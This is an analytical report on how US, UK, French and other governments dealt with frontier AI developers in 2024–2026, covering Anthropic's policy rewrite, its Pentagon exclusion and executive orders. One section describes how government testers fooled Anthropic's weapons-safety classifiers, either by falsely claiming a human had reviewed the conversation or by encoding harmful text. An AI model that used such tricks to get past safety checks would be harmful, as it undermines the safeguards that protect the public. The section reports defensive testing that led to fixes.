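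Anthropic (2026) said it changed its rules because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and one company could not meet some of the requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund write that the old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

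The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the change as part of a trend in which developers weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the change to remain competitive.

The Pentagon would have gained little from Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Hegseth wanted the company to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were in its usage terms. The RSP deals with catastrophic risks and refers to the Usage Policy as a separate document, so even abolishing the RSP would not have met his demand. Anthropic published the new version on Tuesday and refused the demand two days later, a day before Hegseth's Friday deadline.

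The reasoning behind the change is also older than the dispute. Since its second version, dated October 2024, the RSP had contained a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir a month after that version.

The time needed to prepare the new policy is weaker evidence that the contract dispute did not cause the change. Anthropic published a roadmap and an initial risk report with the policy, and it can hardly have written all of this in a few days. But the Pentagon had been pressing it to accept "all lawful uses" since the previous fall, so the work could have begun after the dispute did. A draft from the summer of 2025 that already lacked the pause would rule out the dispute as the cause, although the dispute might still have affected when Anthropic published the policy.

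The US government probably did influence Anthropic's safety policy by not regulating its competitors. Anthropic's main argument was that it could not hold to strict rules alone, and it complained that safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". A law requiring the same safeguards from every developer would have removed most of that argument. The lack of regulation would have had this effect even if Anthropic had never sold anything to the Pentagon.

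Judging by the money involved, investors also have more influence on OpenAI than the Pentagon could. OpenAI announced on February 27 that it had raised $110 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. The $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement is about 0.2% of that. The article also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. A company preparing for investors has reasons to loosen its promises even if it has no military customers.

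Anthropic's new RSP no longer lists nuclear and radiological risks, although the company had worked on them for nearly two years with the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. The deletion remains unexplained, but Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new policy does not require Anthropic to switch off its nuclear classifier, and there is no sign that the Pentagon asked for the change.

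Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times, most recently on May 26, 2026. Anthropic found the pause commitment too great a disadvantage to keep alone, and a developer that refuses a military contract term while its rivals accept it faces the same problem.

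### Employee protest in 2026

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. The employees argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work at the end of the same week.

In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, announced her resignation over the deal. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation. Employees of both companies also backed Anthropic in court.

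Within days of signing, OpenAI's management negotiated the stricter wording on surveillance. The letter and the public criticism that week may both have contributed, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Kalinowski resigned after the March 2 amendment, so the resignation cannot have caused it. OpenAI did not publish any change to the clause on autonomous weapons, the other subject of the letter. Google joined the May agreements for "lawful operational use" and has not published any limits that its employees won.

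The 2018 protest ended a contract, while the 2026 protest achieved at most a better clause. Employees asked for less in 2026, calling in their letter for two limits rather than an end to military work. Refusal had also become riskier for their employers. Google lost one program when it left Maven, whereas Anthropic's refusal led to a government-wide ban. Google's staff also could no longer appeal to the company's written promise on weapons, which Google had removed a year earlier.

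Google employees' successful 2018 protest against Project Maven had limited effect. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons lasted less than seven years. Employees can make a company stop such work, but to keep it from resuming, they have to keep up the pressure for as long as the government wants the work done.

### What developers may have left unsaid

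A developer that fears losing a contract may decide not to criticise the government. Such self-censorship is hard to observe because there is no record of statements that were never made, and an executive who stayed silent out of caution can say he had nothing to add. The developer may also soften criticism before publishing it, or stop hiring people who would want to voice it.

Judge Lin found that the government's treatment of Anthropic chilled debate about AI. Her finding supports the critics, but it does not measure how many people kept quiet. In a retaliation case, a court asks whether the punishment would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and it can answer yes without identifying any company that withdrew an article. The finding also concerns punishment, and a developer that has a government contract and has never been threatened might hold back for different reasons,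 or not at all.

Amodei's memo of February 27 partly blamed politics for the break. After it leaked in early March, he apologised publicly for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Anthropic was still trying to reach a settlement, so he had a strong reason to calm officials down, though he may also have regretted a message written in anger on a very bad day. He still kept the two limits, and Anthropic sued the government within days.

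Research on foreign policy think tanks suggests how to look for subtler effects. In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the think tanks' funding and interviewed analysts and grant managers who work on nuclear weapons. They concluded that money from governments and companies with a stake in those weapons limits what analysts write, partly through self-censorship. They also described a filtering effect, in which certain views become rarer without anyone having to suppress them.

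The interviews used to study self-censorship at think tanks could also work for AI developers, because people will sometimes admit in confidence what they would never put in a press release. Those who agree to talk may have grievances, so interviews are better evidence that self-censorship happens than of how common it is. A think tank may depend on a few donors for its budget, while the Pentagon agreement was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, so the money should matter much less to a developer. Developers may worry more about exclusion than about the money, and think tanks seldom face that threat in the same form.

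Companies with defense contracts have continued to criticize the government. Anthropic kept campaigning for AI regulation and limits on chip exports after it received its Pentagon agreement, and it published its complaint about the anti-regulatory climate on the day of the ultimatum. The Responsible Scaling Policy it released that day also warns that AI systems used "within government" might one day be able to carry out sabotage, a warning that a supplier afraid of offending the government would be unlikely to include.

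OpenAI is a better example for defenders of the contracts than Anthropic, which the Pentagon later excluded. As it announced its own agreement, OpenAI said publicly that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in July it supported legislation on the highest-risk military uses. It does not appear to have lost any work over either statement. A contract holder can evidently disagree with the government in public, at least when it has accepted the government's main term.

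These statements concern regulation, exports and the treatment of a competitor. None criticises a particular military operation that used the company's own model. Such criticism would be the most awkward for a developer to make and also the hardest to make lawfully, since the details are usually classified and the company may not know them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent developer is afraid to object, is forbidden to, or has no objection.

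## Agreements with governments outside the United States

Frontier developers let the British government test their models for safety without a defense contract. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested Google DeepMind's most capable models since it opened in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). No British law required the company to take part. Cases like this help distinguish the effects of working with any government from the effects of the Pentagon's conduct.

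### The three British memoranda

In 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three AI developers. The memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

The first came in February, as the government was changing the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security", according to ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services, and would continue Anthropic's research with AISI on what AI systems can do and the security risks they create.

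OpenAI's agreement followed in July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) first covers the use of AI across government and business, then data centres and other infrastructure. Its last section covers risk and says the work with AISI "may include" a new program for sharing technical information and joint research on safeguards. The memorandum is the only one of the three to mention defense, which it lists among several areas where the parties might develop something together.

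Google DeepMind made the firmest promise. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it promises to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months and to share information on signs that AI progress is speeding up. It will also give British scientists early access to its research tools and explore offering Gemini to government departments.

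| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 14, 2025 | July 21, 2025 | December 11, 2025 |
| What the developer offers on safety | Continued research with AISI | Possibly more information-sharing and research | Priority access to frontier models, joint research |
| What the government offers | Joint work on public services | Joint search for uses and infrastructure sites | Joint work on public services, laboratories and datasets |
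| Money | None | None | None, and the text rules out financial commitments |
| Defense work | Not mentioned | A possible area | Not mentioned, though it covers national cyber resilience |

The DeepMind text also covers procurement in the most detail. It provides that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public contracts. The two earlier memoranda contain only a vague sentence about not prejudicing later procurement decisions.

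DSIT later selected Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum, and the company and the department had worked together in the meantime on bringing AI into public services. Officials may have chosen the best bid, but a rival without those months of contact would have been at some disadvantage, whatever the memorandum said about procurement. AISI is also part of DSIT, so the department promotes, buys and tests AI, though different teams do each job.

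### A flaw that British and American testers found

In September 2025, Anthropic described flaws that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had found in the classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with dangerous weapons. These classifiers are language models that read a conversation and judge whether it is harmful, so an attacker can try to mislead them with text in the conversation. When the testers falsely noted in a conversation that a person had already reviewed it, the classifier let harmful content through. Anthropic says it fixed this flaw. The testers also encoded harmful conversations in a way that the usual checks missed, and Anthropic says it then redesigned its safeguards to address that whole class of attack.

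This is Anthropic's own account, and it does not separate the British testers' findings from the Americans' or give a figure for how much harder the classifiers became to fool. Still, an account of a specific flaw and its repair is much better evidence than a press release about cooperation. The memorandum probably contributed little, because Anthropic was already working with AISI when it signed.

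As with the nuclear classifier, government specialists changed the developer's product. None of the memoranda commits ministers to act on AISI's findings.

Google DeepMind's agreement extends the work from testing to joint research. One project concerns ways to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Another concerns models that follow instructions correctly but still harm the user's wellbeing. Isaac and Larter also promise joint reports. AISI will probably learn more this way than by testing finished models, but it has some reason to avoid embarrassing Google DeepMind, because it will be publishing with a company whose products it evaluates and depends on access that the company may withdraw.

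### The criticism that Britain put adoption first

Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* described the main worry about OpenAI's memorandum, which is that regulators who come to depend on the company's tools may be more inclined to favor it in policy decisions. Critics had already called a separate Google deal that month "dangerously naive", partly because it could make it harder for politicians to regulate technology companies, according to DESIblitz (2025).

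The critics are right about the emphasis. OpenAI (2025) announced its memorandum as a partnership "to accelerate the adoption of artificial intelligence", and both its memorandum and Google DeepMind's discuss security in the final section. But the order of the sections is poor evidence that scrutiny has suffered, since AISI was testing models before the memoranda and continued afterwards. The critics would have a stronger case if DSIT had delayed a rule or softened a finding after it began to rely on a supplier's product. That is easier to imagine now that the GOV.UK assistant uses Claude, because a harsh AISI report on Claude would also be awkward for the officials who chose the model.

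### Mistral and the French armed forces

On March 4, 2025, the French armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a protocol with Mistral, an AI developer based in Paris. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the protocol covers joint research, including on robotics and on models that run inside equipment, and the development of finished products for French defense. At the same event, the minister launched a project to build autonomous robots that operate as a pack.

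A contract followed in December, opening Mistral's models, software and services to all the armed forces and to public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). It runs for three years, and the ministry has not disclosed its value (Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*). For comparison, Mistral has two contracts with Luxembourg's army worth €44 million over five years, or €8.8 million a year, LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reported.

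Army Recognition expected the French army to gain mainly from faster staff work "rather than automating lethal action". By October 2026, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), the uses included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work on a robotic unit called Pendragon. Work on a robotic unit goes well beyond summarising documents, though it does not establish that a Mistral model aims or fires anything.

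The ministry is wary of American suppliers because it wants control over the tools it uses. Mistral says its models will be customised with the armed forces' own data and run on French infrastructure. According to LeMagIT, the French military generally uses software from outside Europe only for non-sensitive work. Mistral is only partly a domestic alternative. Its main investors made it look rather American until ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, bought 11% of the company in September 2025.

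The ministry could probably replace Mistral for routine office work without much trouble, since its own platform, GenIAl, already runs freely downloadable models on military computers and had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. Mistral would be harder to replace for sensitive operational work, because the preference for European software excludes most of the companies that could take over. Mistral might therefore have more bargaining power than Anthropic had with the Pentagon, which found American replacements within months.

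There is no sign that Mistral has used that power to ask for limits, and LeMagIT's and Army Recognition's accounts of the agreement mention none. The company's main selling point to the ministry is that France stays in control, so refusing a lawful French use would probably undermine its pitch.

National control can also make it harder for a state to get outside funding. France sought European money for Arcadia, a military command program involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, but did not get it because the project seemed "too typically French", according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

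### OpenAI's cyber defense partnerships

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected security teams abroad. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted*, the model refuses less than the ordinary GPT-5.5 when an approved user analyses malware or looks for software weaknesses, but it is not necessarily more capable. By June, OpenAI listed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026).

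These partnerships differ considerably. South Korea's science ministry joined OpenAI's program for governments on May 27, after the United States and Canada, and expects to study how attackers could misuse the newest models. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *정부, ‘사이버 보안’ 오픈AI 손 잡았다···오픈AI “한국서 AI는 공공재”* also describes concern that national security information could reach OpenAI. The company replied that it can store data in Korea or, for some customers, not store it at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI gives Japan's megabanks its newest model for cyber defence* (2026) reports that Japan's finance minister announced access for three private banks. This protects banks that matter to the state but gives OpenAI little role in defense policy.

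The results are easier to check than most claims about government AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities, and that developers have published fixes for all four. In a wider review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed about 84 (95%) of the 88 potential issues they assessed. That review used models from more than one developer, so its results don't reflect OpenAI's models alone.

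OpenAI does not publish prices or terms for this work. Free or limited access may lead to sales. When OpenAI announced a partnership with NATO on November 17, the head of NATO's communications agency said that what NATO learns about usage and costs will help it "make informed procurement decisions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

Germany offers some evidence that using a developer's model does not silence officials. Its national cyber agency has access to OpenAI's models, but in October the agency's president, Claudia Plattner, still called the AI industry's voluntary commitments inadequate (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*). OpenAI has used ordinary lobbying to ask Germany to set up an AI safety institute, and declared this in August in the Bundestag lobby register's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026).

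### Testing, punishment and exit compared

| | Is safety testing separate from buying? | What could the state do about a refusal? | Could the developer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes at CAISI; no for the risk briefings in Pentagon contracts | Exclude the company from defense contracts and subcontracts | Yes, but Anthropic puts its losses in the billions |
| United Kingdom | Separate agreements and teams, in one department | Nothing under the memoranda; exclusion is possible under procurement law | Yes, with no legal penalty |
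| France | Apparently not; AMIAD runs the contract and is expected to control its risks | Requisition is possible in a serious threat | Hard before the three years end |
| OpenAI's cyber partners | Usually; not in Poland | Mostly complain or use a rival | Probably, since OpenAI controls access |

In Poland, the same organisation will both test and use OpenAI's models. The research institute NASK will act as the country's AI safety institute and evaluate the models under a new agreement, The News International's *OpenAI partners with Poland’s NASK to strengthen AI safety* reported. NASK also houses the cyber response team that used the models to find six flaws in widely used router software. NASK's staff will know the models well, which should make them better testers, but they will also have a reason to avoid losing access to a tool they rely on.

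Allied governments also have legal powers that could hurt a developer. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers bar a supplier from certain public contracts if they judge it a threat to national security, and France's defense code lets the government requisition goods and services when there is a serious threat. The United States may therefore differ less in its laws than in how willing its officials have been to use them. It may also be that no ally has yet faced a refusal like Anthropic's.

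The closest European case also involved Anthropic, which had limited its hacking-capable model Mythos to about 40 organisations. The European Commission wanted access. After four or five rounds of talks, a Commission spokesman said publicly in May that they were not as far along as its arrangement with OpenAI, according to Dr. Web's *OpenAI öffnet GPT-5.5-Cyber für die EU. Anthropic Mythos noch nicht* (2026). The Commission applied ordinary commercial pressure by praising the more helpful competitor, and it did not try to drive away Anthropic's other customers. But the Pentagon had more to lose from a refusal, because it already relied on Claude, while the Commission was asking for a product it did not have.

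At least one US ally was still willing to work with Anthropic after the American penalty. On April 1, 2026, four weeks after the Pentagon sent its formal notices, the Australian Government (2026) published its own memorandum with the company. The memorandum covers the opportunities of AI and keeping Australians safe.

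## What developers asked for on safety and what Washington adopted

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety. Four days earlier, it had lost its appeal against exclusion from Pentagon contracts (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Mark Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. His company, Meta, was not among the eight with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Neither company needed a current defense contract to take part.

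Five decisions made between October 2024 and the fall of 2026, including the accord, can be checked against the earlier test for influence, which requires a request, a contract that carried it, a changed decision and no better explanation for the change. The results depend partly on what counts as a safety request. Asking the government to test whether models can help people make bioweapons counts, but asking it to approve software faster is a sales request, even if the company says that better software makes the country safer.

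### The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, dated October 24, 2024, made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary tests of frontier models. It also assigned classified testing of nuclear and cyber risks to the Energy Department and the NSA. Anthropic had made a similar public proposal in April 2023, asking for more money for AI evaluation at NIST, which later housed the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute two months before the memorandum.

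Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a large defense contract at the time. OpenAI was doing some work with the Pentagon's research agency, and Anthropic had put Claude on a marketplace for intelligence agencies, but its Palantir deal came the following month. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already called for the memorandum, so officials were going to write it anyway. The companies may have shaped its testing provisions through their agreements and public arguments. Any gains lasted less than 20 months, because Trump rescinded the policy in June 2026.

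The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, nine days after the Pentagon announced its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The developers had already sent their requests to the White House in March, during a public comment period that drew more than 10,000 responses. Anthropic asked the government to keep its ability to test models for national security risks, tighten limits on chip exports and set up classified channels between developers and intelligence agencies. OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal partnership that would spare companies from state AI laws, and Google also wanted federal rules to override state ones. All three urged the government to adopt AI faster.

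The plan gave CAISI, the renamed institute, the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. It also directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and it promised faster federal adoption of AI. It promised better enforcement of chip export controls, while the administration was letting Nvidia resume sales of a restricted chip to China. Anthropic got the testing it had asked for but not the tighter export limits. The July contract awards are unlikely to explain the testing, because the Commerce Department had already given CAISI that role in June.

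### Officials and Claude Mythos Preview

The effect of a contract is best judged by comparison with what happened when Anthropic no longer had one. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of companies and organizations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for the public. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for limited release. RTÉ reported Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser".

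Anthropic says it briefed senior officials across the government on both attack and defense before releasing Mythos preview outside the company. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* quotes its spokesperson saying that bringing the government "into the loop early" was a priority. The article also cites CNBC's report of a call between officials and the heads of Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies. The Treasury then hosted a meeting to make sure the largest US banks understood the risk. At the time, Anthropic had been formally excluded from Pentagon contracts for about a month.

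The agencies' access to the model in April varied, according to Axios and its other reports that month.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos | Two unnamed sources |
| Other parts of the Pentagon | Some use | One unnamed source |
| CAISI | Testing it | Press reports |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Briefed, but without access | An Anthropic official; two unnamed sources |
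| Treasury | Negotiating access | Unnamed sources |

Reuters could not immediately verify the NSA's reported use of Mythos (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). CISA's lack of access is the strangest entry in the table because the agency helps protect banks and power plants from hackers. It had lost more than a third of its staff during Trump's second term, but nobody has established that this was why it lacked access.

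On April 17, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had reached Wiles because "everyone's complaining". Both sides had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government. Afterwards, the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said it had covered ways to collaborate and the balance between innovation and safety.

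Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an official who explained the government's interest in Mythos by pointing to the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and has little reason to care about limits on weapons. Another official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", but conceded, "They're succeeding."

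A company that shows officials a dangerous product gives them reason to intervene as well as to listen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

By September, officials publicly disagreed about Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic". A day later, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He repeated this in November, after Anthropic had signed the accord. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying its terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", much broader restrictions than the two limits Anthropic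 had insisted on in the negotiations. Mythos helped Anthropic with civilian officials but did not settle the argument about weapons and surveillance.

### Whether earlier contracts had opened the door

A defender of the contracts can reply that Anthropic was already well known in Washington in April 2026. It had staff with security clearances, employed former officials and had worked with security agencies for almost two years. One official quoted by Axios said that "all the intel agencies use Anthropic". On this view, ending the Pentagon contract could not erase the contacts and reputation that Anthropic had built through its government work.

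The reply is strongest for the NSA. An intelligence agency would find it much easier to adopt a model from a company with cleared staff and experience of classified networks, and Anthropic had acquired some of that through defense work. The reply is weaker for the other agencies. CAISI's access to Anthropic's models came from a testing agreement signed before the Palantir deal. The White House called the April 17 meeting "introductory", which does not suggest that a Pentagon contract had already created a relationship with Wiles and Bessent. Britain's counterparts to the NSA had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, Axios reported, and no British defense contract was involved.

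The clearest test would be a developer with no government history and a model as capable as Mythos. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, had never sold anything to an agency and told CISA that its new model could break into common web browsers. Officials would presumably want to know more, but would first have to decide whether to believe Larch. CAISI could test the model on software with known flaws and have an answer in days or weeks. Anthropic's record may have shortened that step. If so, its past work with the government made it more credible and sped up the process, but officials met with it because of the model's capability. A testing agreement can provide the same credibility without a sale.

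Official attention won this way may not last. Fortune (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar systems within a few months. He expected Chinese models with freely available weights to match it in another year to 18 months. Once officials can get the same warning and tool from several suppliers, they have less reason to tolerate one they find difficult.

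### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, eight weeks after the release of Mythos, Trump signed an order that deals mostly with the danger Anthropic had described. The order creates a voluntary three-step process for models with advanced cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

First, agencies develop a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Finally, the developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure before wider release. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

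Suppose Larch plans to give a covered model to 20 banks on March 31 and to the public in June. The government could start testing on March 1. But Larch could wait until March 30 to hand the model over, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum and no minimum. If the testers found a serious flaw, the order would not require Larch to fix it or delay the release.

The process resembles what developers were already doing. Anthropic had briefed officials and then released Mythos to selected partners, and OpenAI was preparing a limited release. The order may therefore have turned an industry practice into policy and added the government as an early participant. No public filing shows that Anthropic asked for this particular process, so the similarity is only moderate evidence of influence. Officials who had just learned what Mythos could do might have designed a similar process without any advice.

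There is better evidence that people in the industry delayed the order. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that the delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. An earlier draft had included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

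The calls may not have caused the reduction from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft leaked on May 22, one day after the postponed ceremony. If that was the draft Trump had declined to sign, the reduction came before the calls, which delayed the order but changed little in it. If someone had already revised the draft overnight, the callers may deserve more credit for the reduction. Trump also had his own reason to hesitate, since he feared that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge, Newsday (2026) reported.

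Google, OpenAI and xAI had Pentagon agreements when Trump signed, and Anthropic was barred. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House still included Anthropic when it went over the finished framework with Meta, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The source is a personal blog post, which is weak evidence, but if it is right, two of the four companies had Pentagon agreements for classified work and two did not.

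Contracts may matter more as the order takes effect. The benchmark is classified, so a company with clearances can discuss its results more easily than one without. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so Anthropic would be asking an agency of the department that excluded it to judge its models. Outsiders have little way to follow this process. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to release the unpublished framework and argued that the government should develop it transparently. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers don't take part or if the review period is too short to find the risks.

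### Bills on autonomous weapons and surveillance

Anthropic's two limits concern subjects that Congress could settle by law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The draft would codify the Pentagon directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

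The committee also tried to turn that phrase into specific requirements, the Arms Control Association reported. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and switch to manual control. The military would keep records of how the system selected targets, and the Pentagon's testing office would check that the system works against an enemy that adapts. That office may struggle to do this, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The text would also create a repository of system failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

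The committee's position is far from Anthropic's. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. On domestic surveillance, its draft is less specific than competing bills by other Democratic senators. The draft mostly follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrows heavily from another by Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It leaves out Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

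The senators introduced several bills within weeks of one another, about three months after the government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the same two subjects. The company's dispute with the Pentagon probably made the bills more urgent. If so, a defense contract did help a safety concern reach Congress. Legislators took up the concern after the talks failed and the argument became public, rather than through an official quietly accepting a supplier's advice.

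Much of the text has explanations other than developers' influence. Members of both parties sought the ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023, before frontier developers had significant defense contracts. The human judgment standard comes from a Pentagon directive. OpenAI endorsed legislation on the highest-risk military uses only in July, after the committee had finished its draft.

None of this was law by the middle of October. The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, with Democrats objecting to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The two chambers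 would also have to agree on one text, and rules that appear in only one version could be dropped in the process.

### The White House accord

The accord began at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping in September 2026, where Zuckerberg sat next to House speaker Mike Johnson. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from their conversation. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft before the companies' next meeting with Trump. Huang gathered support among the other guests. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

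The one-page accord calls for four layers of control around companies' most capable models. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The accord also has no penalties or timeline.

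Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Executives or founders of Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House lunch without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Signing had no clear connection to defense work. Four of the six signatories had agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks, as did Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign.

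The accord is strong evidence of industry influence, since one chief executive's draft became the administration's answer to a run of safety failures, but much weaker evidence of influence in favor of safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed a text that does nothing to slow it. He told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words, though the two men probably have different next steps in mind.

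Amodei and his competitors signed an accord that includes outside evaluation and board oversight, and he may have helped get those measures included. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. A company that already does most of this gives up little by signing, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same.

### The five decisions compared

The fifth column of this table gives a verdict on whether a defense contract included the developers' safety requests, and the last column shows how strong the evidence for that verdict is.

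| Decision | What developers wanted | What Washington adopted | Defense work at the time | Did a contract carry it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Anthropic: more government capacity to test AI | Voluntary testing, since rescinded | Small projects and marketplace access | No | Fairly strong |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Anthropic: testing and tighter chip exports; OpenAI and Google: relief from state laws | Testing by CAISI, pressure on states, no tighter chip limits | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for nine days | Probably not | Moderate |
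| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Anthropic: early government involvement with Mythos | Voluntary cyber testing for up to 30 days | Google, OpenAI and xAI; Anthropic barred | Not for Anthropic; unclear for the others | Moderate |
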